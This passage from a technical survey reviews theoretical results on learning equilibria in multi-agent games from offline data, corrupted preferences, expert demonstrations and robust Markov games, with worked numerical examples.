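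*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies one-step games with many players and general payoffs. It proves a rate of 1/n for a penalized Nash equilibrium (NE) but only 1/√n for a penalized coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). To see why, suppose the fitted model overestimates what player i earns under the learned policy. In a Nash equilibrium of the fitted game, the player's policy is also its best response, so the same error appears in the value of following the policy and the value of the best deviation. The error cancels when the two are compared, leaving only squared errors. In a CCE, the players' actions may be correlated through a shared signal, but a deviating player acts independently of that signal. The two values then involve errors at different joint actions, which need not cancel.

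The NE algorithm relies on an equilibrium oracle, while the CCE algorithm uses simple updates by each player, which add an error of order 1/T after T rounds.

As in their work on α-potential games, Chen and Zhang require the data to cover deviations from the reference policy, and their bound for a Nash equilibrium contains an exponential factor, exp(η·m), where m is the number of players. With five actions and a uniform reference policy, η must be about 16 to ensure that the penalty hides at most 0.1 of each player's gain from deviating. For ten players, the factor is then about 10⁷⁰, so the method cannot approximate an ordinary equilibrium among many players.

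### Preferences that an attacker has altered

All these guarantees assume that the records are genuine. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who reads the whole dataset and changes a fraction ρ of it arbitrarily. Each record contains two episodes, without their rewards, and a label for each player showing which episode that player prefers. A player prefers the first episode with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is the player's total reward in the first episode minus their total reward in the second. The transitions and rewards are linear in d known features.

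The method first estimates each player's rewards by a form of maximum likelihood that discards suspicious records. It then computes upper and lower estimates of the rewards and values and, like the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, returns the policy with the smallest estimated gap. Because the method learns the rewards only from comparisons, the data must cover differences between the features of two episodes as well as the features of single steps.

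If the data cover all feature directions, the part of the gap caused by corruption grows almost in proportion to ρ. Under unilateral coverage, the bound grows as √ρ. For ρ = 0.01, these rates give 0.01 and 0.1, before multiplying by the other factors. The second case is harder because the learner must guard against every reward function that fits the data, while coverage holds only for an equilibrium of the true reward function. More data reduce the ordinary estimation error but not the part due to corruption.

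Ignoring coverage constants, the bound multiplies √ρ by m·H^(5/2)·d^(3/4), which is about 30,000 for ten players, ten steps and 20 features. In that case, where returns can be as large as 45, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 only if the attacker changes no more than about one record in a billion. The theorem describes how the damage scales but gives no useful guarantee for realistic amounts of corruption. For a CCE, a version that runs in quasi-polynomial time has the same √ρ dependence.

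### Choosing a representation from the logs

The results above also assume the function class is given. In practice someone has to choose it, often by comparing how well several models predict held-out data. This can select the wrong model for a game, because held-out data shows how the players behaved, not what would happen if one of them deviated.

Suppose two players independently choose action 1 with probability p in the data, and a model omits a payoff c that arises only when both choose it. The omission adds c²p² to the average squared error on data from this distribution. If the first player deviates and always chooses action 1, the omission adds c²p instead, which is 1/p times as large. For p = 0.05, the error from the omission after the deviation is 20 times the error it causes on held-out data.

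Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, propose a selection method for one-step games. Their models differ in interaction rank, the largest number of players whose actions appear together in one term of the payoff. A low rank needs less data but may leave out important interactions. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a model of each rank on half of the data, compute a CCE of each model, and mix it with the logged behaviour to get a candidate policy.
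2. List every candidate policy, together with every policy that results when one player switches to a fixed action.
3. On the other half of the data, compute confidence intervals for the squared error of every model under every policy in this list.
4. Return the lowest rank whose worst error, by the upper ends of its intervals, is within a set tolerance of the best. If the list includes joint actions that the logs can never contain, or if the intervals are too wide, return no answer.

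The same intervals can be used to certify how close a candidate policy is to a CCE. With high probability, its true CCE gap is at most the sum of its gap in the fitted model, the square root of the upper error bound under the candidate policy, and the square root of the largest upper error bound under a deviation. This holds even if the true payoffs belong to none of the model classes, but the learner must know the logging probabilities.

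A learner sometimes has to decline to answer, for the same reason as in the 2×2 example. Wang and colleagues describe two games whose logs look the same because player 1 never chooses action 1 in them, although switching to that action earns 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other.

In simulations with three players and two actions each, the method returned an answer only when the logs could contain every joint action, and then in 92% of runs. The median certified bound on the gap was about 0.27, and none was as low as 0.05. Payoffs in these games ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, so the gap could not exceed 0.56. The true gap was typically about 28% of the certified bound.

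The new method did slightly better on average than selection by ordinary held-out error. The comparison covered games whose true rank was higher than that of any available model, and used ordinary selection whenever the new method gave no answer. The new method lowered the average CCE gap of the selected policy by about 0.014. It did better in 49% of games, the same in 25% and worse in 26%. A simpler rule that used the same deviations without confidence intervals lowered the average gap by about 0.017, but it provides no certificate.

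The method also becomes harder to use as the number of players grows, because it computes a separate interval for every joint action. In tests with up to eight players (only 256 joint actions), it returned far fewer answers when the logs had little data on some actions.

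## Learning an equilibrium from expert demonstrations

The datasets in the last two sections contained rewards or preferences. Imitation learning uses only states and actions recorded from experts, and assumes that the experts acted well. This suits tasks such as driving, where recordings are plentiful but a reward function is hard to write down. In the multi-agent version, the experts play an equilibrium, and the learner must return a policy with a small equilibrium gap without ever observing the game's rewards.

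The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood. In a small game, the policy matches how often each action was taken in each state. If a player took an action in 30 of its 40 recorded visits to a state, the policy takes that action there with probability 0.75. In states missing from the data, the policy chooses uniformly at random.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two measures of success. The value gap is how much lower a player's return is when everyone follows the learned policy instead of the experts' policy. The regret gap is the learned policy's equilibrium gap minus the experts'. The two measures are equal for a single agent, but in a game the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is nearly as large as the highest possible return.

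### A perfect copy with a large gap

For example, in a small game based on their construction, two players always receive the same reward, each has actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, and an episode lasts H steps.

- At the start, the pair (a₂, a₁) leads to a state s₁. Every other pair leads to a path on which both players earn nothing.
- At s₁, the pair (a₂, a₁) leads to a path on which both players earn 1 at each of the remaining H − 2 steps. Every other pair leads to the path without rewards.

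The experts play (a₁, a₁) at the start and would play (a₃, a₃) at s₁. They receive no reward, but this is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by deviating alone. Player 1 can reach s₁ by switching to a₂, but player 2 would then play a₃, so player 1 could not reach the rewards. Player 2 cannot reach s₁ by changing only its own actions.

The recordings never contain s₁. Suppose the copy plays (a₁, a₁) there. It still visits the same states, takes the same actions and earns the same return as the experts. But if player 1 deviates to a₂ at both steps, it now earns H − 2. With H = 10 steps, the equilibrium gap is 8, compared with 0 for the experts. If the copy instead chooses uniformly at s₁, the gap is 8/3, and more recordings would not reduce either gap.

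Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a deviating player's gain into three parts: what the same deviation would gain against the experts, the value gap, and the difference between what that player earns against the copy and against the experts. Copying makes the value gap small. The third part depends on what the other players do in states that only the deviation reaches.

### The behaviour cloning bound

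Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, gave the first bound on the number of demonstrations, for discounted zero-sum games. Let (μᴱ, νᴱ) be the experts' policies and (μ̂, ν̂) the copies. Let d(s; μ, ν) be the discounted share of time that play under (μ, ν) spends in state s. The deviation concentrability coefficient is

C(μ̂, ν̂) = max over μ, s of d(s; μ, νᴱ)/d(s; μᴱ, νᴱ) + max over ν, s of d(s; μᴱ, ν)/d(s; μᴱ, νᴱ),

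where μ ranges over the best responses to ν̂, and ν over the best responses to μ̂. With N recorded episodes, the gap is at most of order

C(μ̂, ν̂)/(1 − γ)² · √(S·A/N).

Let μ be player 1's best response to ν̂. Because the experts are in equilibrium, μ earns at most the value of the game against the expert νᴱ, so player 1's gain over that value against ν̂ is at most V(μ, ν̂) − V(μ, νᴱ). This difference is small if ν̂ is close to νᴱ, on average, in the states reached when μ plays against νᴱ. The data only let us estimate the average over states reached when the experts play each other, so the coefficient C includes a ratio that converts this average into the one we need.

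The condition resembles unilateral coverage but compares only states, because the experts' actions already show equilibrium play. In the 2×2 example from the section on coverage, a learner could not distinguish the two games using data with rewards, but it could using demonstrations, since the experts play (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2.

### Why knowing the transitions is not enough

In the game with the hidden state s₁, a learner that knew the transitions could avoid the trap by having both players choose a₃ at s₁, since neither could then leave the recorded path by deviating there. Freihaut and colleagues construct zero-sum games in which the learner has no such option. A simpler game shows the idea.

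At the start, the experts' pair of actions leads to a path with zero reward, and every other pair leads to s₁. There player 1 chooses among ten actions, each leading to a different final state. One of these states gives a reward of 0 forever, and each of the others gives player 1 a reward of −1 per step. Player 1's expert knows the safe action, so player 2 gains nothing by leading the game to s₁.

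The learner knows where each action leads but not the rewards in the final states, and the demonstrations never visit s₁. It therefore cannot distinguish between ten versions of the game, one for each safe action. Averaged over the ten versions, its imitation policy picks the safe action with probability 1/10. With γ = 0.9, player 2 then gains about 7.3 on average, out of a possible 8.1, by leading the game to s₁. The coefficient is infinite because going to s₁ is a best response to the expert, but the experts never go there.

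Such failures can occur even when the coefficient is finite at the experts' own policies. Suppose the safe action earns player 1 a reward of 0.5 per step instead of 0, and only player 2 can lead the game to s₁. Player 2 would now lose by going there against the expert, so every best response to the experts stays on the recorded path. But a copy that guesses at s₁ loses 0.85 per step on average, so player 2 gains by going there against the copy.

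*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a three-state game in which every learner can end up with a gap of at least (H − 1)/60. It also shows that some games require on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations, where C_max is the largest value of the coefficient over all policies the learner might return. This is because the learner needs about 1/ε² visits to a critical state, and the experts go there only about once in C_max episodes. Behaviour cloning needs about H⁴·S·A·C_max²/ε² episodes, so its dependence on ε is the best possible.

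### Asking the experts during learning

The coefficient disappears if the learner can send the game into new states and ask the experts what they would do there. Tang and colleagues proposed BLADES, an algorithm that queries the experts under every possible deviation. With ten states and three actions, one player has 3³⁰ deviations, about 2·10¹⁴.

The first paper by Freihaut and colleagues avoids this enumeration. Its algorithm MAIL-BRO assumes a subroutine that returns a best response to the current copy, and needs about S·A²/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) queries. A second algorithm, MURMAIL, doesn't need that subroutine. It instead trains an opponent to visit states where the copy and the expert differ, which raises the number of queries to order 1/ε⁸.

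Their later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, separates exploration from copying. To learn player 2's policy, it does the following:

1. It lets the expert act for player 2. For each state and step, it trains player 1 to reach that state at that step as often as possible, using an artificial reward.
2. It plays new episodes in which player 1 follows a random choice among the policies from the training runs, and records the expert's actions.
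3. It clones player 2's policy from these records.

The algorithm then swaps the roles. Apart from states that are almost unreachable, no deviation visits a state and action more than 2·S·A·H times as often as the records do. This factor replaces C_max. The total is about

H⁷·S³·A³/ε² queries,

and the dependence on ε is optimal, because even some one-state games require 1/ε² queries.

That figure excludes the training runs, in which the expert also has to act. With the paper's settings, these runs add about H⁸·S⁴·A²/ε expert actions. For ten states, five actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the total is about 4·10¹⁴ expert actions. Behaviour cloning from fixed demonstrations has a smaller bound unless C_max exceeds roughly 900, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both approaches avoid the curse of multiagency because only one player deviates at a time while the others follow the experts.

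### What features add to the coverage condition

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to linear Markov games with many states. Each player i has a known feature vector φ(s, aᵢ) of length d. When the other players follow the experts' policies, player i's expected rewards and transition probabilities must be linear in φ. This is weaker than the conditions for marginal function classes in an earlier section, which must hold for a whole set of the other players' policies. The experts' policies must also be close to policies that choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(η·φ·θ), for some weights θ.

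The new coefficient, C_φ, is the largest value of √(φ̄ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̄), where φ̄ is the average feature vector at some step when one player plays a best response to some policy and the others follow the experts. Λ is the average of φφᵀ under the experts' play, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. Since transitions are linear, the expected copying error at the next step is a linear function of φ̄. If this function is small on the experts' features, it is also small on any φ̄ that those features cover well.

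Suppose the experts' actions have features (1, 0) 99% of the time and (0, 1) 1% of the time, and each kind of action leads to its own group of half a million states. A deviation that always takes the second kind of action visits the second group 100 times as often as the experts do, so C_max is at least 100, while C_φ is √100 = 10. S·C_max² in the tabular bound is then at least 10¹⁰, and d·C_φ² in the linear bound is 200.

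Features can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but the experts still need to visit the states that matter. If they never reach a state, the probability of moving to it is zero under every feature vector in their play, and so under every linear combination of those vectors. A deviation that reaches the state must therefore use a feature vector that is not such a combination. The bound then gives no useful guarantee, however many episodes the learner has.

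A learner that can query the experts can look for feature directions with little data. The interactive algorithm of Viano and colleagues gives the exploring player an artificial reward for reaching them, records the experts' actions and then clones those actions. The number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states. The table omits logarithmic factors and constants that bound the size of the weights.

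| Method | Experts answer queries | Expert data for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, tabular | No | H⁴·S·A·C_max²/ε² episodes |
| MURMAIL, tabular | Yes | H¹²·S⁴·A⁵/ε⁸ queries |
| MAIL-WARM, tabular | Yes | H⁷·S³·A³/ε² queries |
| Behaviour cloning, linear | No | H⁵·d·C_φ²/ε² episodes |
| Interactive algorithm, linear | Yes | H⁷·d⁴/ε² queries |

In experiments, two players raced to a corner of a 3×3 grid. Behaviour cloning fitted the demonstrations perfectly, but its equilibrium gap stayed large with either one feature per state and action or 80 hand-designed features. The gap fell to zero with features from a linear neural network. The interactive algorithm succeeded with both feature sets on which cloning had failed.

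Viano and colleagues also tested a deep-learning version, which has no theoretical guarantee, on Connect Four, with a perfect solver as the expert. Playing first, it won 21% of games against an approximate best response, while behaviour cloning won none. Against a moderately noisy solver, it won 81% and behaviour cloning won 21%. The first player can force a win in Connect Four, so a perfect copy of the expert would have won every game.

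### No bound from the imitation error alone

Practitioners usually measure how closely the copy matches the experts on recorded states. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) measures this error by averaging the distance Σₐ |π̂ᵢ(a | s) − πᵢᴱ(a | s)| for each player over the states the experts visit, then taking the largest of these averages. It shows that in general games, no bound on the equilibrium gap goes to zero as this error does. In the game at the start of this section, for example, the copy has an error of zero but a gap of H − 2.

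If the experts visit every state, a copy with exactly zero error is identical to them. But a small positive error gives no guarantee that holds across all such games. In a game adapted from one of their proofs, player 1 can reach a final state by a shortcut of one step or a detour of 50 steps. In the final state, player 2 chooses at every step whether to take 1 from player 1 or to give player 1 a reward of 1 and earn nothing. The expert for player 2 always takes, so the expert for player 1 chooses the detour.

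With γ = 0.9, the experts spend a discounted share of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of their time in the final state. A copy that gets player 2's action wrong only in that state has an imitation error of about 0.01, but player 1 can gain about 8.9 by taking the shortcut. Lengthening the detour can make the error as small as we like, while the gain stays close to 9.

The behaviour cloning bound is consistent with this because it multiplies the imitation error by the coverage coefficient. The shortcut visits the final state about 175 times as often as the experts do, and a longer detour raises this ratio as fast as it lowers the error. A small error is therefore informative only if the coefficient is also bounded, and the learner usually cannot compute such a bound from the demonstrations.

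Matching only how often the experts visit each state is weaker still. In a three-state game by Bergerault and colleagues, the experts visit all three states equally often and earn 2/3 per step on average. An imitator that takes different actions also visits the states equally often, but earns −1 per step.

A learner also cannot, in general, compute the smallest gap among all policies at a given distance from an equilibrium, because this problem is PPAD-hard even in a known two-player game with one step.

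### When a small error does guarantee a small gap

The imitation error gives a useful bound if each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a best response whatever the other players do. A deviating player then cannot do better than follow the expert, which keeps the game mostly in recorded states. For n players and an imitation error of ε_BC, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

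gap ≤ 2n·ε_BC/(1 − γ)².

With two players, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4, out of a possible 20.

Most games of interest have no dominant strategies. For these games, a more general version of the bound adds a term δ(ε_BC) to the numerator. This term limits how far a player's best response can move from the expert's policy, on the states the experts visit, when the other players' policies change by ε_BC. If δ(ε_BC) goes to zero as ε_BC does, so does the bound. In the detour game, δ(ε_BC) does not go to zero, because a tiny error switches the best response from the detour to the shortcut. Bergerault and colleagues suggest that entropy penalties help because they smooth best responses, as the penalties in the previous section do, but the guarantee then covers only the penalized game.

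Bounds are also possible in mean-field games, which model a population so large that one player's deviation does not affect it. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) bounds the gap by the cloning error times a factor that includes 2·(1 + L)^H/L², where L measures how sharply the game and the experts' policy respond to changes in the population. The bound goes to zero as the cloning error does, but for L = 1 and H = 20 steps this expression is about two million. If the error is instead measured as in adversarial imitation, the factor grows only as H².

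## When the environment differs from the one that produced the data

Policies trained in a simulator, or on last year's traffic, are usually deployed in environments with somewhat different transitions. An equilibrium of the training game may not be an equilibrium in the new environment.

Suppose two robots each choose between a bridge and a road. If both take the bridge, they reach the goal with probability 0.9 in the simulator, and each earns 1 if they do. A robot that takes the road earns 0.8 whatever the other does, and a robot alone on the bridge earns nothing. In the simulator, both taking the bridge is a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that switches to the road earns 0.8 instead of an average of 0.9. If the probability is only 0.7 on the real bridge, each robot earns an average of 0.7 and could gain 0.1 by switching, so both taking the bridge is no longer an equilibrium.

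A small change in the environment can lead to a very different outcome. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, describe a game between a fisherman and the police in which the fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. At the Nash equilibrium, he receives no punishments when one parameter of the environment is 0.051, but loses his licence when it is 0.049.

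### Robust Markov games

A robust Markov game gives each player i an uncertainty set Uᵢ of possible transitions around those of the training game, which the literature calls the nominal transitions. The player judges a joint policy by its worst case:

Vᵢ^rob(π) = min over P′ in Uᵢ of Vᵢ(π; P′).

The robust equilibrium gap replaces ordinary values by these:

gap^rob(π) = maxᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ^rob(π′ᵢ × π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ^rob(π) ].

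Most results measure the size of the set by the total variation distance, TV(q, p) = ½·Σ |q(s′) − p(s′)|. For every step, state and joint action, player i allows any distribution of the next state within distance ρᵢ of the nominal one, so an adversary may move up to ρᵢ of the probability from some next states to others. With ρ = 0.2, the bridge is worth 0.7 in the worst case. The robust gap is then 0.1 if both players take the bridge and zero if both take the road.

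The adversary chooses separately for each step, state and joint action, so a learner can compute the worst case backwards from the last step. If u(s′) is the value of the next state, the robust backup is

T_ρ(p, u) = min over q with TV(q, p) ≤ ρ of Σ q(s′)·u(s′).

The minimizing q takes a share ρ of the probability from the best next states and gives it to the worst state.

### What the choice of set decides

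The choice of distance determines which changes the players prepare for. Total variation allows transitions to states that never occur in training. The KL divergence rules them out because it is infinite whenever q gives positive probability to such a state, so players using a KL set can prepare for known hazards becoming more frequent but not for new ones. The risk-averse players of Gonzales and colleagues also plan for altered transitions, but they penalize the distance instead of setting a fixed limit on it.

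A larger uncertainty set makes the players look less far ahead. The adversary can send a share ρ of the probability to the worst state, so differences between next states are weighted by 1 − ρ. The spread between the best and worst state values at step h is therefore at most 1 plus (1 − ρ) times the spread at step h + 1. Applying this bound at every step limits the spread to 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the spread never exceeds 2, however long the game. With ρ = 1, the players' actions have no effect on the worst-case future, so only immediate rewards matter.

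A larger set can therefore make learning easier. With a simulator of the nominal game, Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues find a robust NE, CE or CCE from about

S·H³·J·D/ε² transitions, where D = min{H, 1/ρ},

Here J is the number of joint actions and ρ is the smallest radius of any player. When ρ is below 1/H, the bound equals the plug-in bound for ordinary games. With H = 10 steps and ρ = 0.5, it is five times smaller than the plug-in bound. The lower bound replaces J with A, the largest number of actions of any player, which left open whether the number of samples must grow exponentially with the number of players.

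### Why robustness can bring back the curse of multiagency

In ordinary games, Q-FTRL avoids the factor J because it needs only one simulated next state to sample a marginal Q-function. This works because expected values are linear in the transition probabilities. The same argument doesn't apply to robust backups, which are nonlinear in those probabilities.

*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the players choose one of two joint actions with equal probability. One leads to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1, and ρ is 1/2. The robust backups are 0 and 1/2, so their average is 1/4. If the learner instead pools the next states from both joint actions, each state appears half the time, and the robust backup of that distribution is 0.

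No statistic of a single next state can remove this bias, because its average is linear in the distribution that produced the state. A statistic whose average is correct for both joint actions above would therefore average 1/4 for a third joint action that leads to either state with equal probability, where the correct answer is 0. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues avoid the bias by estimating the transitions of every joint action separately, which is why their sample count includes the factor J.

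### Two ways to avoid it in small games

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) changes the uncertainty set. It averages the nominal transitions over the other players' actions, then allows any transitions within distance ρᵢ of that average. Each player therefore has one set for each combination of a state and one of its own actions, and these sets change when the other players change their policies.

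This also changes the meaning of the equilibrium. In Wang's example, the value is now 0 instead of 1/4. With a separate set for each joint action, the adversary can move half of the probability within each one, which lowers the value only when that joint action would have led to the good state. With a set around the average, the adversary can move the full half away from the good state. The same ρ therefore allows a stronger adversary, and an equilibrium for one kind of set need not be one for the other. Shi, Gai and colleagues defend their choice with experiments in behavioural economics, in which people judged the risk of the overall outcome rather than assessing each possible action of the others separately.

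Their algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, follows Q-FTRL but draws a batch of next states in each round for every state and every action of each player. The batch estimates the averaged transitions, and the player applies the robust backup to it. About H³/ε² rounds with H²·D/ε² samples each give a total of

S·H⁶·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)·D/ε⁴ transitions

for a robust CCE. Their formula for the CCE gap needs a correction, however. It takes the maximum over deviations separately for each product policy that the mediator might draw, as if the deviating player knew which one it was. A small gap would then mean that some drawn policy is close to a Nash equilibrium, and the query lower bound from an earlier section rules out finding one from so few samples, even in one-step games. The guarantee is plausible only for a player who commits to a deviation before the draw, as in an ordinary CCE.

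Wang's paper, from November 2026, shows that small games do not require the change of set. In each round, the players draw one joint action from their current policies, and the learner queries the simulator n times for that joint action alone. Every player computes the robust backup of this batch with its own values and radius, and passes the result to a bandit algorithm. Since the batch never mixes joint actions, the averaging happens after the backup, as it should. The bias of the backup is at most the spread of the values divided by 2√n, regardless of the number of states. The total is

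S·A·H⁵·D⁴/ε⁴ transitions

for a robust CCE with a separate set for each joint action, assuming known rewards. For ten steps, five actions per player and ρ at most 0.1, this is smaller than the bound with J at ε = 1 if there are ten players. At ε = 0.1, it takes at least 12 players. Both comparisons leave out constants and logarithms.

### Linear functions with a simulator

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, May 2026) combines the averaged sets with a separate linear function class for each player. Player i knows a vector φᵢ(s, aᵢ) of d features. For every joint policy of the other players, player i's averaged nominal transitions and rewards must be linear in φᵢ. The altered transitions in the uncertainty set don't have to be linear.

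Their first algorithm uses a simulator and works backwards through the steps:

1. For each player, it selects at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs of a state and an action whose features cover all directions well.
2. In each of K rounds, it queries these pairs about N times in total, with the other players following their current policies, and fits the nominal transitions and rewards by regularized least squares.
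3. It computes robust Q-values from the fitted model and updates every player's policy by exponential weights.
4. After the last round, it averages the estimates and adds a bonus to get the values for the step before.

With N of order H⁴·d³/ε² and K of order H⁴/ε², it finds a robust CCE from about

H⁹·d³/ε⁴ transitions.

The formula gives the number of queries for one player. If m players each query their own pairs, the total is m times as large. Neither count depends on the number of states, which may be infinite.

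The assumption severely limits the games that the theorem covers, because it requires linearity for every policy of the other players. By the earlier argument about completeness for all Markov policies, the players' actions can then affect the next state in at most d·m states per step, even if the state space is infinite. Gai and Shi describe their assumption as strictly weaker than linearity in features of the joint action. But two joint features can describe a game in which actions affect the next state in infinitely many states, and their assumption rules out such a game.

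| Result | Uncertainty set | Functions | Equilibrium | Transitions from a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | For each joint action | Table | NE, CE, CCE | S·H³·J·D/ε² |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Around the average over the others | Table | CCE | S·H⁶·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)·D/ε⁴ |
| Wang | For each joint action | Table | CCE | S·A·H⁵·D⁴/ε⁴ |
| Gai and Shi | Around the average over the others | Linear | CCE | H⁹·d³/ε⁴ per player |

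### States that never occur in training

A learner that can only play episodes of the training game also cannot observe states that never occur in that game. Suppose two players earn 1 at each of ten steps in training, whatever they do. With ρ = 0.05, the uncertainty set allows a move to an icy road that never occurs in training. On the ice, one of player 1's two actions still earns 1 per step, and the other earns nothing.

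If player 1 takes the right action on the ice, the ice does no harm and the robust value is 10. If player 1 takes the wrong action, the robust value is about 8.0, because the adversary can move the game onto the ice with probability 0.05 at every step. Training never reveals which action is right, however many episodes it runs. Averaged over the two possibilities, every policy loses about 1 per episode, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes K. With a simulator, the learner could start on the ice and try both actions.

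*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) proves a lower bound of order ρ·H·K on the regret in two-player games with this problem. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) obtains a lower bound of order ρ·K·min{H, J}. The difficulty resembles missing data in a fixed dataset, except that here the learner cannot fill the gap even though it chooses its own policies.

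The total variation backup can also be written as

T_ρ(p, u) = c + max over α ≥ 0 of { E[ min(u(s′) − c, α) ] − ρ·α },

where c is the lowest value of any state and s′ follows the nominal transitions. For the bridge, this is the maximum of 0.9·α − 0.2·α for α up to 1, which is 0.7. The learner can estimate the expectation from training data, but c may belong to a state it has never seen.

Farhat and colleagues therefore assume that each player has failure states, where it earns nothing and play can never return to ordinary states. Then c is 0, and the algorithm has nothing to learn about the worst state. It estimates the transitions, adds optimistic bonuses to the robust values and computes an equilibrium at each state. It finds a robust NE, CE or CCE from about S·H³·J·D/ε² transitions, the same order as Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues need with a simulator. Zheng and Lin make a similar assumption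 about the lowest value and use linear functions of the joint action, so their number of features can grow with J.

KL sets need no failure states, but Farhat and colleagues' bound for them contains a factor of either exp(2H²) or one over the smallest positive transition probability. They also prove that the regret for a robust NE can be of order √(K·J) without any unseen states, and suggest that dependence on J may be unavoidable. Wang points out that exponential dependence is expected for Nash equilibria even in ordinary games. Wang's bound shows that a learner with a simulator can avoid this dependence for a robust CCE.

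Gai and Shi instead give the learner more access by letting it play episodes in an altered environment. The learner supplies a value function, and the environment uses the transitions in the uncertainty set that are worst for that function. This resembles adversarial training in robotics, where engineers deliberately create difficult conditions. The learner supplies pessimistic value estimates, plays under the altered transitions up to step h − 1, and switches to the nominal transitions at step h, because only the nominal transitions are linear.

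Its regret over T rounds is of order d·A·H²·√T, so about H⁴·d²·A²/ε² rounds suffice for a robust CCE. Each round uses about m·H·T² episodes, so the total is of order m·H¹³·d⁶·A⁶/ε⁶ episodes, which is still polynomial in the number of players. The restriction on states where actions matter applies here too.

### General function classes in zero-sum games

*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, October 2026) studies general classes of Q-functions for two players. Player 1 maximizes a single payoff, which player 2 and the adversary both minimize. If each player instead planned for its own worst case, the game would no longer be zero-sum. For example, suppose player 2 pays 1 unit to player 1 with probability 0.9, and ρ = 0.1. Player 1 would then plan on receiving 0.8 units, while player 2 would plan on paying 1.

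The paper rules out unseen states by assuming that the worst-case transitions stay within states the learner can learn about from nominal play. It also assumes that play under those transitions visits any state and pair of actions at most C times as often as the learner's past data contain them. C is a concentrability coefficient for data the learner collects itself. If the learner mixes in uniformly random actions 10% of the time and each player has ten actions, C is at most 1,000 times the corresponding ratio for states alone. That ratio depends on the radius of the uncertainty set, and random actions cannot make it finite if the ice never occurs in training.

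The algorithm extends the approach of *The Power of Exploiter*. The quantities that serve as α in the backup are functions of the state and both actions, drawn from a second function class. The learner fits them on old data, keeps them fixed while it tests candidate Q-functions on new data, and follows the most optimistic candidate that passes. With probability p, one player instead plays a best response to the other in the fitted game, to reach states that would be visited only if a player deviated.

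Besides the conditions on the states, Zhou and Wei assume that

- the Q-function class is complete for the robust minimax operator;
- the second class contains nearly optimal functions for the backup, with a bounded loss and finite coverings;
- the learner can solve the matrix game at each state to within a small error.

The regret over K episodes is then at most of order

H + [ H·B·√(d·K) + H·K·(ε_dual + ε_eq) + K·ε_appr + p·H·K ]/(1 − p).

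Here d is a robust version of the Bellman-Eluder dimension, and B bounds the loss used to fit the backup. The errors ε_dual, ε_eq and ε_appr come from the second class, the matrix games and the Q-function class, respectively. If these errors are zero and p is about 1/√K, the average regret falls below ε after about H²·B²·d/ε² episodes, provided the coverage constants don't worsen as p shrinks.

Beyond the listed conditions, this general theorem assumes that the tests keep the learner optimistic and that the errors of the Q-functions and of the fitted backup stay within stated limits. Zhou and Wei prove such limits for tables and for linear classes with further conditions on the data. If the linear learner explores only through the best responses, its regret grows as K^(2/3), so it needs on the order of 1/ε³ episodes.

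Low regret in this sense also does not imply a robust equilibrium. Each term in the regret is V⋆ − V(μₖ, νₖ), where V⋆ is the robust value of the game and the learner chooses both policies. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. The value is 0. If both players always show heads, the term is −1, yet player 2 could gain 2 by switching to tails. *The Power of Exploiter* avoids this problem by evaluating the main player against its worst-case opponent.

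For general function classes, the only guarantee for learning by interaction is therefore this conditional bound on one-sided regret in zero-sum games. Of the results above, only those of Gai and Shi and of Zheng and Lin guarantee a robust equilibrium with function approximation, and both require linear functions.
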